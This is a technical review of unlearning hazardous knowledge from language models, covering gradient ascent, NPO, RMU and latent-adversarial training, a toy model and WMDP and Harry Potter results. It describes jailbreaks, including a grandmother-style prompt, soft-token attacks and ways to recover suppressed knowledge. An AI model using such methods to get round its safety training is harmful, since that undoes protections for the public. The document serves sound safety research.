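# Whether latent-adversarial unlearning deletes hazardous knowledge or hides it

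## What unlearning is, and what it would mean for knowledge to be gone

Machine unlearning is the attempt to make a trained model lose something it has learned, without retraining it from scratch. The problem first came up in privacy law. The European Union's data protection regulation lets people demand the erasure of their data, but it is unclear what erasure should mean once a company has trained a model on those data. Jang, Yoon and colleagues (2022), in *Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models*, tried the simple method of running ordinary training in reverse on the passages the model had to forget.

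Researchers have since applied the same methods to hazardous knowledge. A language model trained on much of the internet learns facts that would help someone modify a pathogen or break into a network. Developers mostly deal with this by training the model to refuse, but people keep finding jailbreaks, prompts that get around the refusal. Unlearning is meant to be more robust, because a jailbreak can't extract knowledge the model no longer has. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) made this argument and introduced a test of hazardous knowledge and a method for removing it.

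Whether the promise holds depends on whether training deletes the information or obfuscates it. *Deletion* means that the information is no longer in the model's weights, so the model would have to be taught it again. *Obfuscation* means that the information is still in the weights, but the model doesn't ordinarily use or reveal it. The two can look identical to someone who only types questions. Obfuscation may be enough for a company that serves its model over the internet and never releases the weights, which is the kind of company Li and colleagues had in mind. The difference matters much more once a developer publishes the weights, because anyone can then fine-tune or edit the model. Latent-adversarial methods add an adversary to plainer unlearning methods in an attempt to make removal more durable. In targeted LAT, for example, the model is trained while an optimised disturbance of its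 hidden activations pulls it towards the unwanted answer.

### Weights, activations and two sets of text

A language model has weights, which stay fixed once training ends, and activations, which it computes afresh for every input. It splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector called the residual stream at each token position. Each layer reads that vector, uses its own weights to compute an update, and adds the update to the vector. After the last layer, an output matrix turns the vector into a probability for each possible next token.

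A model's knowledge is stored across many of its weights, and a relevant prompt makes a fact appear in the activations. A training method can therefore keep a fact out of the residual stream, or keep it from reaching the output, while leaving the weights that store it mostly unchanged. This possibility is the main reason it is hard to tell whether unlearning has deleted knowledge or hidden it.

Unlearning methods use a forget set of texts whose knowledge the model should lose and a retain set of texts on which its behaviour should stay the same. Li and colleagues built their biology forget set from PubMed research papers and their cybersecurity forget set from passages collected on GitHub. They also prepared retain sets of harmless biology and computing texts, but general Wikipedia text gave better results because retain text too close to the forget set tended to reteach the forgotten material.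 With Wikipedia as the retain set, however, training failed to separate introductory virology from hazardous virology, and the models' scores on ordinary virology and computer security also fell sharply.

### Measuring hazardous knowledge

WMDP, short for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, is the standard benchmark. It has 3,668 four-option multiple-choice questions: 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. Li and colleagues had academics and technical consultants write them, at a cost of more than 200,000 dollars. The questions avoid truly dangerous information and ask about its precursors, related topics and components. To test whether they are a good proxy for dangerous knowledge, the team held back 122 biology questions that experts considered too sensitive to publish. Two models scored about the same on the private and public questions, both before and after unlearning,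 which is decent evidence that the proxy works. Li and colleagues did not try to unlearn chemistry because they doubted the safety gain would outweigh the damage to the model's general abilities.

The scoring compares the probabilities the model gives to the letters A, B, C and D and takes the highest as its answer. It does not use what the model would say in conversation, so that a refusal is not mistaken for ignorance. The target is 25%, the score expected from guessing.

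In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) tested Zephyr-7B, a small open model used in many of these experiments. It scored 64.4% on the biology questions before unlearning and 29.9% after unlearning with RMU, the method from the WMDP paper. The second score is slightly above chance, although scores like it are often described as chance. A model that guessed on all 1,273 questions would score within about 2.4 points of 25% about 95% of the time. The surplus could come from remaining hazardous knowledge, or from general biology and skill at ruling out implausible options, and the score alone isn't enough to tell which. A score far below 25% wouldn't show that the knowledge was gone either, since a model has to know the right answer to avoid it reliably. Łucki and colleagues reported their main results on biology because Zephyr-7B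 starts at only 42.9% on the cyber questions, which leaves much less room for a drop.

According to Li and colleagues, a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge that would help an attacker, but one with a high score may still be unable to combine what it knows into a working plan. Because a multiple-choice score measures outputs, it cannot by itself show whether a fact has been deleted or hidden.

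### Gradient ascent and its repairs

Write $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ for the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ gives to the text $y$ after the prompt $x$. Ordinary training lowers the prediction loss, $-\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)$. Gradient ascent, or GA, raises it on the forget set, which amounts to minimising

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GA}} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right].$$

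Gradient ascent (GA) rests on the idea that if descent on these texts put the knowledge in, ascent should remove it. But the loss has no lower bound. For a token with probability $p$, GA pushes on the logit (the raw score from which the model computes the probability) with size $1-p$, so the push grows towards its maximum as the token's probability approaches zero and there is nothing left to unlearn. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, call the result catastrophic collapse, in which the model quickly loses all general usefulness and outputs gibberish.

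One repair is to minimise $-\log(1-p)$ instead of $\log p$ for each token of the forget set, where $p$ is the token's predicted probability. Both losses fall as $p$ falls, but the new one cannot go below zero, and its gradient with respect to the token's logit has size $p$. Training therefore strongly suppresses tokens that the model predicts confidently, and has little effect on them once they become unlikely. It also barely affects a token that starts at a probability of 1%, even if that 1% reflects something the model knows.

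Negative preference optimisation, or NPO, measures progress against the original model. Zhang and colleagues started from direct preference optimisation, a common way of training a model on pairs of better and worse answers, and dropped the better answer. What remains is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\left[\log\left(1+\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right],$$

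where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before unlearning and $\beta$ is a positive constant. The gradient equals that of GA multiplied by a weight for each example,

$$W = \frac{2\,\pi_\theta^{\beta}}{\pi_\theta^{\beta}+\pi_{\text{ref}}^{\beta}}.$$

At the start, the two models assign the same probability to each answer, so $W$ is 1 and NPO begins as GA does. With $\beta = 1$, the weight drops to about 0.18 when an answer has become ten times less likely, and to 0.002 when it has become a thousand times less likely. As $\beta$ goes to zero, the weight stays at 1 and NPO becomes GA. For a simple logistic model, Zhang and colleagues proved that the distance from the starting weights grows linearly with the number of training steps under GA, but only logarithmically under NPO.

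Experimenters usually add a retain term to these losses, most often the ordinary prediction loss on the retain set. This protects the rest of the model but doesn't fix a weakness that GA and NPO share, which is that both act on the probability of particular strings. Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Distinguishable Deletion* that probabilities over the vocabulary must sum to one, so lowering the probability of the listed answer raises the probability of something else, and the loss doesn't constrain what that is. A model can therefore reduce the loss by becoming less likely to produce a sentence while still retaining the fact it expresses.

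### RMU

Representation misdirection for unlearning, or RMU, leaves the output probabilities alone and works on the residual stream. Let $h_\ell(x)$ be the activations at a chosen layer $\ell$ and $h_\ell^{\text{ref}}(x)$ those of the original model, which stays frozen. RMU minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RMU}} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\left\lVert h_\ell(x)-c\,u\right\rVert^2 + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{retain}}\left\lVert h_\ell(x)-h_\ell^{\text{ref}}(x)\right\rVert^2 .$$

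Both *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) and *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) describe $u$ as a random vector of length one, with entries drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, that is generated once and fixed throughout training. The constant $c$ sets how far the target is from the origin. The first term pushes the activations of every forget-set token towards the same meaningless point, the second keeps the activations on harmless text where they were, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between them. *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) explains that experimenters tune which layer's activations are used and which layers' weights may change.

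*Forget What Comes Next* (2026), which counts RMU among the most widely used unlearning methods, describes the effect as a collapse: if all hazardous prompts end up at the same point, the later layers have nothing from which to predict the next word. Łucki and colleagues observed the symptom in RMU models' output, which turns to gibberish on hazardous topics.

The formula also shows that RMU cannot change the layers above $\ell$. The loss depends only on activations at layer $\ell$, which the layers above don't affect, so those layers receive no gradient and their weights stay exactly the same. If RMU deletes anything, it does so in the layers at or below $\ell$. The upper layers keep whatever they stored but stop getting the input that would make it useful.

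### Three standards for "gone"

Researchers who ask whether knowledge has gone tend to have one of three standards in mind, and they do not always say which.

The oldest definition compares the model with one that never saw the data. Yoon, Jun and No (2026) state it formally in *Position*. Let $D$ be the training data and $F$ the forget set. Unlearning is exact if the models it produces follow the same probability distribution as models trained from scratch on $D$ without $F$. The definition compares distributions because training involves chance, so two runs on the same data give different weights. Hardly anyone can achieve this with a large model, so in practice people only require the distance between the two distributions to stay below some tolerance. Experimenters may measure that distance by comparing weights or by comparing behaviour on some set of prompts. The choice matters because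 a model that hides its knowledge well could pass the behavioural comparison.

Testing this standard requires a retrained model, which is practical only in small set-ups such as TOFU, a benchmark built on the biographies of 200 invented authors. Researchers fine-tune a model on all the authors, make it forget some, and compare the result with a model fine-tuned only on the rest. Of the methods Zhang and colleagues tried for removing a tenth of the authors, only NPO with a retain term produced a model that kept most of its usefulness and was statistically indistinguishable from the retrained one. WMDP has no such comparison because its forget texts are a sample from a field of knowledge and do not include everything a given model read about it.

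A second standard is that the weights themselves hold no information about the forgotten facts. Someone with the weights and unlimited skill would then be no better at guessing those facts than someone without them. This is what one would want to know about a published model, but no experiment can establish it directly, because nobody can try every way of extracting information from several billion numbers.

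Łucki and colleagues use a third definition, which replaces the ideal reader with actual attacks. They count unlearning as failed if there is even one way to recover substantial accuracy, either without changing the weights or by changing them with data almost unrelated to the forgotten knowledge. They restrict the data because any model will learn biology from biology papers, so recovering accuracy that way is no evidence that the model had kept the knowledge. It is hard to tell whether training has taught a model something new or restored what it already had. One approach is to train it on some of the forgotten facts and test it on others.

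If the weights hold none of the knowledge, there is nothing to recover, so a model that meets the second standard also meets the third. Deletion, as defined above, requires both. One successful recovery proves obfuscation, at least for the facts recovered, but even a hundred failed attacks don't prove deletion, because another attack might succeed.

The retraining standard can conflict with the other two. Suppose the forget set contains research papers reporting that a certain virus grows best in a certain cell line, and a textbook in the retain set mentions the same fact. A model trained from scratch without the papers will learn the fact from the textbook. This model meets the retraining standard by definition, yet the fact is in its weights and a plain question is enough to elicit it. A second model, from which the fact has been completely removed, meets the standards for weights and recovery.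 It fails the retraining standard because it can't answer a question that the retrained model answers correctly. Someone who wants their private data removed from a model should ask for the first kind of model. For hazardous knowledge, the second kind is better, because an attacker can use the fact regardless of which document the model learned it from.

### Suppression, attenuation, forgetting

*LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the literature up to mid-2026, sorts unlearning outcomes into three levels. In behavioural suppression, the model no longer produces the forgotten content under standard prompting, but the knowledge may persist in its parameters. In representation-level attenuation, the trace of that content in the model's internal representations is weaker, but partial recovery may still be possible. In true forgetting, the top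 level, the model behaves like one trained without the forget set, and neither its outputs nor its representations contain anything attributable to the removed data.

Shankar and colleagues match each level to a kind of attacker. Suppression works against casual users who see only the model's answers. Attenuation makes extraction harder for an attacker who also knows the model's architecture or which unlearning procedure the developer used. Only true forgetting offers any protection against someone who has the weights. They conclude that suppression is enough for copyrighted text under standard conditions, that hazardous knowledge requires true forgetting, and that none of the method families they reviewed achieves it. Their account of NPO gives a concrete example of Yang and colleagues' complaint. Probability removed from the exact answer can shift to paraphrases of it, so the model may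 still convey the meaning of the listed sentence after it stops producing that sentence.

The scheme is useful for ranking attackers, but it has two weaknesses as a description of where knowledge is. Its top level combines the retraining standard with the absence of information, and the example of the virus and the textbook shows that a model can have either one without the other. Its middle level is about "representations", which are activations, and these can stop showing knowledge that the weights still hold. RMU operates at this level, and its loss leaves every layer above the chosen one unchanged. A weak trace in the activations could therefore result from either partial deletion or thorough obfuscation.

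Yoon and colleagues want to reserve "machine unlearning" for the retraining standard, which would exclude most of this work. They classify GA and NPO as output suppression because these methods lower the likelihood of chosen outputs. They classify RMU as obfuscation of internal representations, meaning that it distorts activations so that the model becomes unreliable on certain inputs. This is narrower than obfuscation as defined earlier, which covers any case where the knowledge stays in the weights unused. Yoon and colleagues describe WMDP as a measure of capability suppression.

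Yoon and colleagues argue, in part, that an unlearning request may not define what should be forgotten. "Forget how to make a bomb" doesn't specify a set of documents, so somebody has to decide whether it covers only step-by-step instructions or also a good deal of ordinary chemistry. That is a policy decision, and retraining cannot settle it. They also object to how unlearning is measured. If a benchmark rewards a model for failing to give the reference answer, a blanket refusal gets the top score, even though a model that had never seen the data would often give a partly correct answer. They worry that such scores will lead researchers to build better suppression and still call it removal.

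The complaint about measurement is the stronger of the two for hazardous knowledge, and it doesn't depend on the complaint about vocabulary. Retraining equivalence is the wrong goal for hazardous knowledge, so a method's failure to achieve it may not matter. The paper explicitly sorts methods by the aim of the work, so its categories don't show what any method does to the weights. GA and NPO do change the weights, and a loss designed to suppress an answer could in principle destroy the knowledge behind it, but experiments are needed to establish whether it does.

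## How latent-adversarial unlearning trains a model

GA, NPO and RMU each compute their loss on forget-set text as the model ordinarily processes it. Once that loss is low, further training changes the weights little, even if they still hold the knowledge. Latent-adversarial unlearning uses the same losses but computes them while a small vector, added to the residual stream, pushes the model towards producing the forget-set text. The model must therefore learn not to produce the text even when the vector is present.

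Latent adversarial training is a variation on adversarial training, in which developers search for inputs that make a model misbehave and then train it to behave well on them. The search is hard for language models because prompts are made of discrete tokens, which can't be improved by small continuous adjustments. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, searched instead for disturbances to the model's hidden activations. They reasoned that such a disturbance could set off a failure that would otherwise take a very unusual prompt. The disturbances stood in for jailbreaks and other surprises that developers can't list beforehand, not for an attacker who can edit activations.

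### One training step

A transformer can be split in two at a chosen layer. The lower layers compute the residual stream $f_\theta(x)$ from a text $x$, and the rest of the model, $g_\theta$, turns that stream into next-token probabilities. The model's output is ordinarily $g_\theta(f_\theta(x))$. During latent-adversarial training, it is $g_\theta(f_\theta(x)+\delta)$, where the latent perturbation $\delta$ has length at most $\epsilon$.

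A step begins with a forget-set text, say a paragraph from a virology paper with tokens $t_1, t_2, \ldots$ The training program runs the text up to the cut. Then it holds the weights fixed and looks for the perturbation that makes the model best at predicting the paragraph. GA-LAT is a method from Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*. It uses the ordinary prediction loss for this search:

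$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{attack}}(\delta) = -\sum_j \log P\big(t_j \mid g_\theta(f_\theta(t_{<j})+\delta)\big).$$

The search uses projected gradient descent, which repeats the update

$$\delta \leftarrow \Pi_\epsilon\big(\delta - \eta\,\nabla_\delta \mathcal{L}_{\text{attack}}\big).$$

Each repetition moves $\delta$ a short way in the direction that makes the paragraph more likely. If $\delta$ is then longer than $\epsilon$, the projection $\Pi_\epsilon$ shrinks it to length $\epsilon$; otherwise, the projection leaves it alone. For example, if $\epsilon$ is 1 and $\delta$ has length 1.5, the projection multiplies $\delta$ by two thirds. Without this limit, the perturbation could overwhelm whatever the model had computed from the text.

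After a few repetitions the program freezes $\delta$, leaves it in place and updates the weights to make the paragraph unlikely. GA-LAT does this with the bounded repair of gradient ascent, now computed on the perturbed model:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}}(\theta) = -\sum_j \log\Big(1-P\big(t_j \mid g_\theta(f_\theta(t_{<j})+\delta)\big)\Big).$$

The same update includes a retain loss, the ordinary prediction loss on Wikipedia text. The formula for this loss has no perturbation, although the accompanying description includes the perturbation in both terms. Sheshadri and colleagues also mixed in unperturbed training on Alpaca, a set of instructions with good answers, because it kept the process stable. After each update, the program discards $\delta$ and starts again with a new batch and a new perturbation. The finished model runs without perturbations.

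Under GA-LAT's loss, the adversary increases the gradient on forbidden tokens that unlearning has already made unlikely. The gradient on a token's logit has size $p$, the token's current probability. Suppose unlearning has reduced a forbidden token's probability to 2%, and a perturbation raises it back to 70%. The gradient is then 35 times as large as in ordinary unlearning, which would have almost stopped suppressing the token. Under unbounded gradient ascent, the gradient has size $1-p$, so the same perturbation would shrink it from 0.98 to 0.3. The smaller gradient would still affect different weights, because it flows through a model that is likely to produce the token.

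This costs computing time. With six search steps, each forget-set batch needs about seven forward and backward passes where plain unlearning needs one.

### Untargeted and targeted adversaries

Casper and colleagues used an untargeted adversary. Let $y$ be the output the developer wants for the input $x$, and $\mathcal{L}$ the prediction loss. The training problem is

$$\min_\theta \sum_i \max_{\lVert\delta_i\rVert\le\epsilon} \mathcal{L}\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x_i)+\delta_i),\,y_i\big).$$

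The inner maximisation finds the perturbation that pushes the model furthest from the wanted output, and the outer minimisation trains the model to produce that output anyway. Any failure to produce the wanted output counts, so if that output is a refusal, a perturbation that makes the model answer with nonsense has succeeded.

In targeted LAT the adversary has a particular bad output $\tilde y$ to elicit, and the two sides minimise different losses:

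$$\delta_i^{*} = \arg\min_{\lVert\delta_i\rVert\le\epsilon} \mathcal{L}\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x_i)+\delta_i),\,\tilde y_i\big), \qquad \min_\theta \sum_i \mathcal{L}\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x_i)+\delta_i^{*}),\,y_i\big).$$

In targeted training, a perturbation succeeds only if it brings out the output the developer has named, such as a bomb recipe, so producing nonsense doesn't count. Sheshadri and colleagues compared targeted and untargeted adversaries on refusals, but not on unlearning. Targeted training gave much better protection against two kinds of jailbreak and similar or slightly better protection against most of the others.

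The distinction largely disappears when the loss is some form of gradient ascent. The developer's only aim on the forget set is to make the text unlikely, so the disturbance that does most harm to that aim is the one that makes the text likely. Yuan, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Knowledge Unlearning*, accordingly wrote what they call Latent Adversarial Unlearning, or LAU, as a single min-max problem. With $\mathcal{L}$ as the ordinary prediction loss on the forget-set text $y_f$, it is

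$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\Big[\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\kappa} \mathcal{L}\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x_f)+\delta),\,y_f\big)\Big],$$

where $\kappa$ plays the part of $\epsilon$. The perturbation brings the loss on the forbidden text as low as it can, and the weights then raise that lowest value. Yuan and colleagues argue that any adversarial prompt has to work by changing the hidden activations. A model that withstands every small change there should therefore withstand the prompts too, and nobody has to find them.

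That argument covers a prompt only if the prompt's effect at the chosen layer is no larger than $\kappa$. Casper and colleagues also point out that some hidden states don't correspond to any input, so part of the training may go into resisting perturbations that no prompt could cause. They tried to limit this by clipping the perturbed activations to the range of values seen elsewhere in the batch.

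### How the published methods differ

GA-LAT and RMU-LAT are the versions that researchers have trained on hazardous knowledge, using the WMDP biology and cybersecurity texts and the same Zephyr-7B model as Łucki and colleagues. Sheshadri and colleagues generally perturbed four evenly spaced layers at once, with a separate limit on the length of each layer's perturbation. For GA and GA-LAT, they updated the weights through low-rank adapters, small trainable matrices whose product is added to each weight matrix, which restricts each change to a limited number of directions.

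In RMU-LAT, the weight update minimizes the RMU loss, whose forget-set term penalizes the distance between activations at layer $\ell$ and a fixed random point $c\,u$. The adversary has a different objective, because it still looks for the perturbation that best restores the forbidden text at the model's output. The perturbation is applied only when computing the forget-set term. Sheshadri and colleagues tried perturbing several positions and found that the residual stream just before layer $\ell$ worked best.

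This position has a consequence that follows from the arithmetic of the residual stream. Let $h$ be the stream just before layer $\ell$, and $m(h)$ the update that layer $\ell$ adds to it. With the perturbation present, the stream after the layer is

$$h+\delta+m(h+\delta).$$

For layer $\ell$'s output to equal $c\,u$, its update must equal $c\,u-h-\delta$, so the layer has to learn to detect the perturbation $\delta$ and subtract it. RMU-LAT trains weights only in layer $\ell$ and the two layers below it, and those two run before the perturbation is added. The layers above $\ell$ stay unchanged, as in plain RMU. Cancelling the perturbation and moving the activations to a meaningless point fits the description of blocking fairly directly. The training may also damage knowledge stored in the three layers, but the loss is not evidence that it does.

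An adversary that is too strong can also prevent RMU from unlearning at all. When Sheshadri and colleagues moved the perturbation down to layer $\ell-2$, they had to reduce the limit on its length to avoid this.

A third method, WHP-C-LAT, builds on "Who's Harry Potter", an earlier technique that fine-tunes a model on a version of the Harry Potter books with the distinctive names and details replaced by generic ones. The "C" stands for a contrastive loss, which trains the model towards the generic text and away from the original, while the adversary pushes it back towards the original. The method's forget set is a series of children's novels, so any success is only indirect evidence that it can remove knowledge about pathogens.

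Yuan and colleagues derived two methods from LAU, AdvGA and AdvNPO. Both add one perturbation at layer 4 of a Llama model with seven or eight billion parameters, optimise it for six steps on each batch, and then take an ordinary step on the weights. The forget and retain losses have equal weight. The retain loss, where there was one, was either the usual prediction loss or a penalty for drifting from the original model's predictions. Yuan and colleagues tested the methods on unlearning news articles and facts about famous people such as Stephen King. For the famous people, they made the forget set by prompting the original model to write what it knew about the person.

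AdvGA raises the prediction loss without a bound, as gradient ascent does. AdvNPO puts the perturbed model into the NPO loss. In terms of probabilities, this is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{AdvNPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\left[\log\left(1+\left(\frac{\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\kappa}\pi_\theta(y\mid x,\delta)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right].$$

The paper prints a ratio of prediction losses where NPO has a ratio of probabilities, but it presents the method, AdvNPO, as NPO with an adversary added. The original model in the denominator is not perturbed, and this changes when training slows down. Plain NPO slows down once an answer has become unlikely. If a perturbation can still restore that answer's original probability, the ratio returns to 1 and AdvNPO continues at full strength. It slows down only when the answer is unlikely even under the best perturbation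 found in six steps.

Researchers choose the layer and the limit on the perturbation's length largely by trial and error. Yuan and colleagues tried the perturbation at different layers of one model and found that it worked best near the input, had no effect at the word embeddings, and made less difference the closer it was to the output. Casper and colleagues, who perturbed the fourth of 32 layers in their language-generation experiments, say that the size of a perturbation is hard to interpret or to choose on principle. This makes it hard to use the limit as a measure of how well the model has forgotten.

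Newer work keeps the same basic loop. In *AGTAO*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) first unlearn without an adversary, because early attacks made training unstable. They then apply the perturbation only when the gradient of the unlearning loss is small, and they limit the perturbation's largest entry rather than its length. A separate term discourages updates for which the forget and retain gradients conflict. They describe the worst perturbation as a proxy for the model's "most vulnerable retention pathways", the routes through which forgotten material is easiest to recover. If that is right, training against the perturbation should damage those routes, but the loss measures only whether the model produces the forbidden text.

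### A toy case with two solutions

The following example is an invented illustration and doesn't describe any real model. A question has two possible answers, and the model stores the right one as a single coordinate $s$ of the residual stream, which is $+1$ for one answer and $-1$ for the other. The output logit is

$$z = 4\,\operatorname{sign}(s)\,\max(|s|-\tau,\,0),$$

with a threshold $\tau$ of 1. A logit of zero means that the model gives each answer 50%. Since the size of $s$ is exactly 1, this is what ordinarily happens, and the model looks as though it has forgotten. But if a perturbation pushes $s$ by 0.5 in the direction of the right answer, the size becomes 1.5 and the logit 2, and the model gives the right answer a probability of 88%.

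Training against that push can succeed by setting $s$ to zero, which deletes the knowledge, or by raising the threshold to 1.5 and leaving $s$ unchanged, which does not. Either way, the model stays at 50% with or without the push, so the unlearning loss is the same.

| State of the toy model | No push | Push of 0.5 towards the right answer | Doubling $s$ | Push of 1.5 towards the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
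| Before adversarial training ($s=\pm1$, $\tau=1$) | 50% | 88% | 98% | over 99% |
| Threshold raised ($s=\pm1$, $\tau=1.5$) | 50% | 50% | 88% | 98% |
| Both changed halfway ($s=\pm0.75$, $\tau=1.25$) | 50% | 50% | 73% | 98% |
| Coordinate set to zero ($s=0$, $\tau=1$) | 50% | 50% | 50% | 88% |

The doubling column in the table, like the others, gives the probability of the right answer. It helps distinguish hidden knowledge from deleted knowledge because someone can double $s$ without knowing which answer is right. If the right answer appears, it must have come from the model.

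Raising the limit on the perturbation doesn't rule out the hiding solution. For a perturbation of any size $\epsilon$, a threshold of $1+\epsilon$ keeps the model silent and leaves $s$ intact.

The solution training reaches depends on more than the unlearning loss. In this model, shrinking $s$ and raising $\tau$ reduce the perturbed logit equally fast, so if training can change both, it moves each by 0.25 and stops at the halfway state in the table. The trace of the answer is then weaker, but its sign still gives the answer every time, so the model has lost no information. The retain loss could change which solution training reaches. If harmless facts pass through the same threshold, raising it would harm them, and training will tend to shrink $s$ instead. If the model also uses $s$ for something harmless, the retain loss penalises shrinking it, and training will tend to raise the threshold.

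*Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) conjectures that existing unlearning methods suppress sensitive output at the point where the model turns hidden states into words, while the knowledge remains in the hidden states. This resembles the raised threshold. But the conjecture is about unlearning methods in general, so it gives no particular reason to think that training with an adversary has the same effect.

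### The case for removal

Sheshadri and colleagues expected training against latent attacks to do more than hide knowledge. They start from evidence that fine-tuning tends to change a model superficially, leaving its underlying capabilities the same. Activations inside the model represent things more abstractly than the input does, so an attack on them should reach the mechanism behind an unwanted behaviour more directly. They hypothesise that training against such attacks helps remove "neural circuitry responsible for unwanted behaviors", meaning the weights that work together to produce those behaviours.

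The toy case gives an argument for their view. Before any adversarial training, the model is already silent and shrinking $s$ wouldn't change the loss, so plain unlearning doesn't change $s$, however long it runs. Once the perturbation pushes $s$ over the threshold, the gradient of the loss with respect to the size of $s$ jumps from zero to about 3.5. The adversary therefore makes it possible for gradient descent to delete dormant knowledge, though the halfway state shows that deletion isn't guaranteed.

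Hiding might also be harder in a real model than in the toy model. Training applies fresh perturbations to thousands of texts, and GA-LAT's general recipe puts them in several layers. If blocking the perturbations needed a separate defence for each fact and each route, weakening the stored facts might be easier. But one general mechanism that detects hazardous biology and garbles the output could block all of them, and plain RMU already has something close to that.

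Sheshadri and colleagues tried to find perturbations that stop the model from recognising a passage as Harry Potter but preserve its meaning. They compared the model's activations on the original books and on generic rewrites of them, then rescaled the perturbations to follow the directions in which those activations vary. Unlearning was weaker, but they had also introduced low-rank adapters in the same experiment, so it isn't clear that the perturbations were the cause.

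Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that their results "support but do not yet confirm" the removal hypothesis, and they leave the analysis of mechanisms to future work. Their unlearning experiments measured what the models output before and after further attacks. Removal would make a model more resistant to these attacks, but so would a higher threshold in the toy case. When Casper and colleagues first suggested targeted adversaries for unlearning, they wanted to train a model never to output a set of harmful strings, even under attack from a latent adversary. Suppression fits that goal as well as removal does.

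### When the perturbation carries the answer

The training method gives a further reason to doubt that resistance means removal, though this is an inference that these papers have not tested. The program fits the perturbation to the forbidden text, so the perturbation can carry information about that text into the model. If it does, the model may produce the text without recalling it from stored knowledge, and an update that suppresses the text trains the model to ignore the information in the perturbation. Such an update could improve output blocking without removing stored knowledge.

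In the last column of the toy table, a push of 1.5 towards the right answer makes the model 88% confident even when $s$ is zero and the model knows nothing. This happens because whoever chose the push already knew the answer. A push of 1.5 the other way would make the model just as confident in the wrong answer. Training against pushes that large would have to raise the threshold even when there was no knowledge left to delete.

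Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models*, showed that fitted vectors can carry a lot of information. They optimised soft tokens, which are vectors placed among a prompt's word embeddings that don't have to match any real word. A single soft token was enough to make a model output a random string of 150 characters. They drew each character from a set of 94, so the string contained nearly 1,000 bits of information, none of which the model could have learned beforehand. In tests on TOFU's invented authors, models needed about three soft tokens to give the target answers, whether they had learned about the authors, had learned about them and then unlearned them, or had never been trained on them.

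Latent perturbations are more restricted than that. Chen and colleagues optimised for up to 3,000 steps per soft token to obtain the random strings and mention no limit on the length of their vectors, whereas AdvGA and AdvNPO take six steps. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reports that unrestricted soft tokens soon bring an attacker's success rate close to 100%, so its experiments include soft tokens capped at the average length of an ordinary word embedding. How much of the forbidden text a latent perturbation can carry should depend on its length limit, the number of search steps and how much of the text the model already predicts. A short perturbation might only activate knowledge the model already has, while a long one might supply the text itself. RMU may have failed to unlearn under large perturbations at layer $\ell-2$ because they supplied the text,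 though unstable training would also explain the failure.

A control experiment could help show whether the information comes from the perturbation or from the model. Researchers could fit perturbations of the same length to false statements that the model has never learned, written in the same style as the forget set. If the false statements are as easy to bring out as the true ones, most of the information is coming from the perturbation. If the true ones are much easier, the model is contributing its own knowledge, and training against the perturbation at least acts on that knowledge.

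One result from Yuan and colleagues fits neither explanation neatly. When they reduced the number of search steps to zero, leaving only a small random vector, their unlearned model still forgot more than it did with no perturbation. More steps helped up to a point and then made forgetting worse. A random vector contains no answer and isn't aimed at the circuitry that stores one. Some of the benefit of latent-adversarial training may therefore come from unlearning under noise, which makes the model's failure less dependent on the exact activations the forget-set texts produce.

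## Latent-adversarial and plain unlearning compared by their outputs

The simplest way to measure the adversary's effect is to train two models with the same unlearning method, one with the adversary and one without, and compare what they write. Sheshadri and colleagues did this with the Harry Potter books, and Yuan and colleagues with facts about famous people. In both experiments, the model trained with the adversary usually revealed less of the material it was meant to forget, as GA-LAT and RMU-LAT also did on the WMDP questions.

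### Harry Potter on Llama-2

Sheshadri and colleagues trained WHP-C and WHP-C-LAT from Llama-2-7B-chat, a small open chat model. They gave each model prompts that referred to the Harry Potter books, then used GPT-4 to check the continuations for references that weren't in the prompt. A continuation scores 1 if it contains a name or detail unique to the books, 0.2 if it contains only something typical of them, such as wizards, and 0 if any reference is vaguer than that. Familiarity is the average score. A familiarity of 0.04 could mean that 4 in 100 continuations named something unique to the books, or that 20 in 100 mentioned wizards.

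They repeated the test with the prompts translated into Spanish, and with a jailbreak in which the user is forgetting the books their grandmother once read to them. They also ran two versions with text added before the prompt, one with a three-paragraph summary of the series and the other with the first ten lines of the first book. The table also gives scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

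| Test | Original model | WHP | WHP-C | WHP-C-LAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompts | 0.533 | 0.044 | 0.042 | 0.027 |
| Spanish | 0.683 | 0.040 | 0.038 | 0.012 |
| Jailbreak | 0.463 | 0.059 | 0.066 | 0.034 |
| Summary in context | 0.575 | 0.071 | 0.116 | 0.039 |
| First lines in context | 0.705 | 0.037 | 0.032 | 0.028 |
| MMLU (higher is better) | 0.467 | 0.463 | 0.456 | 0.439 |

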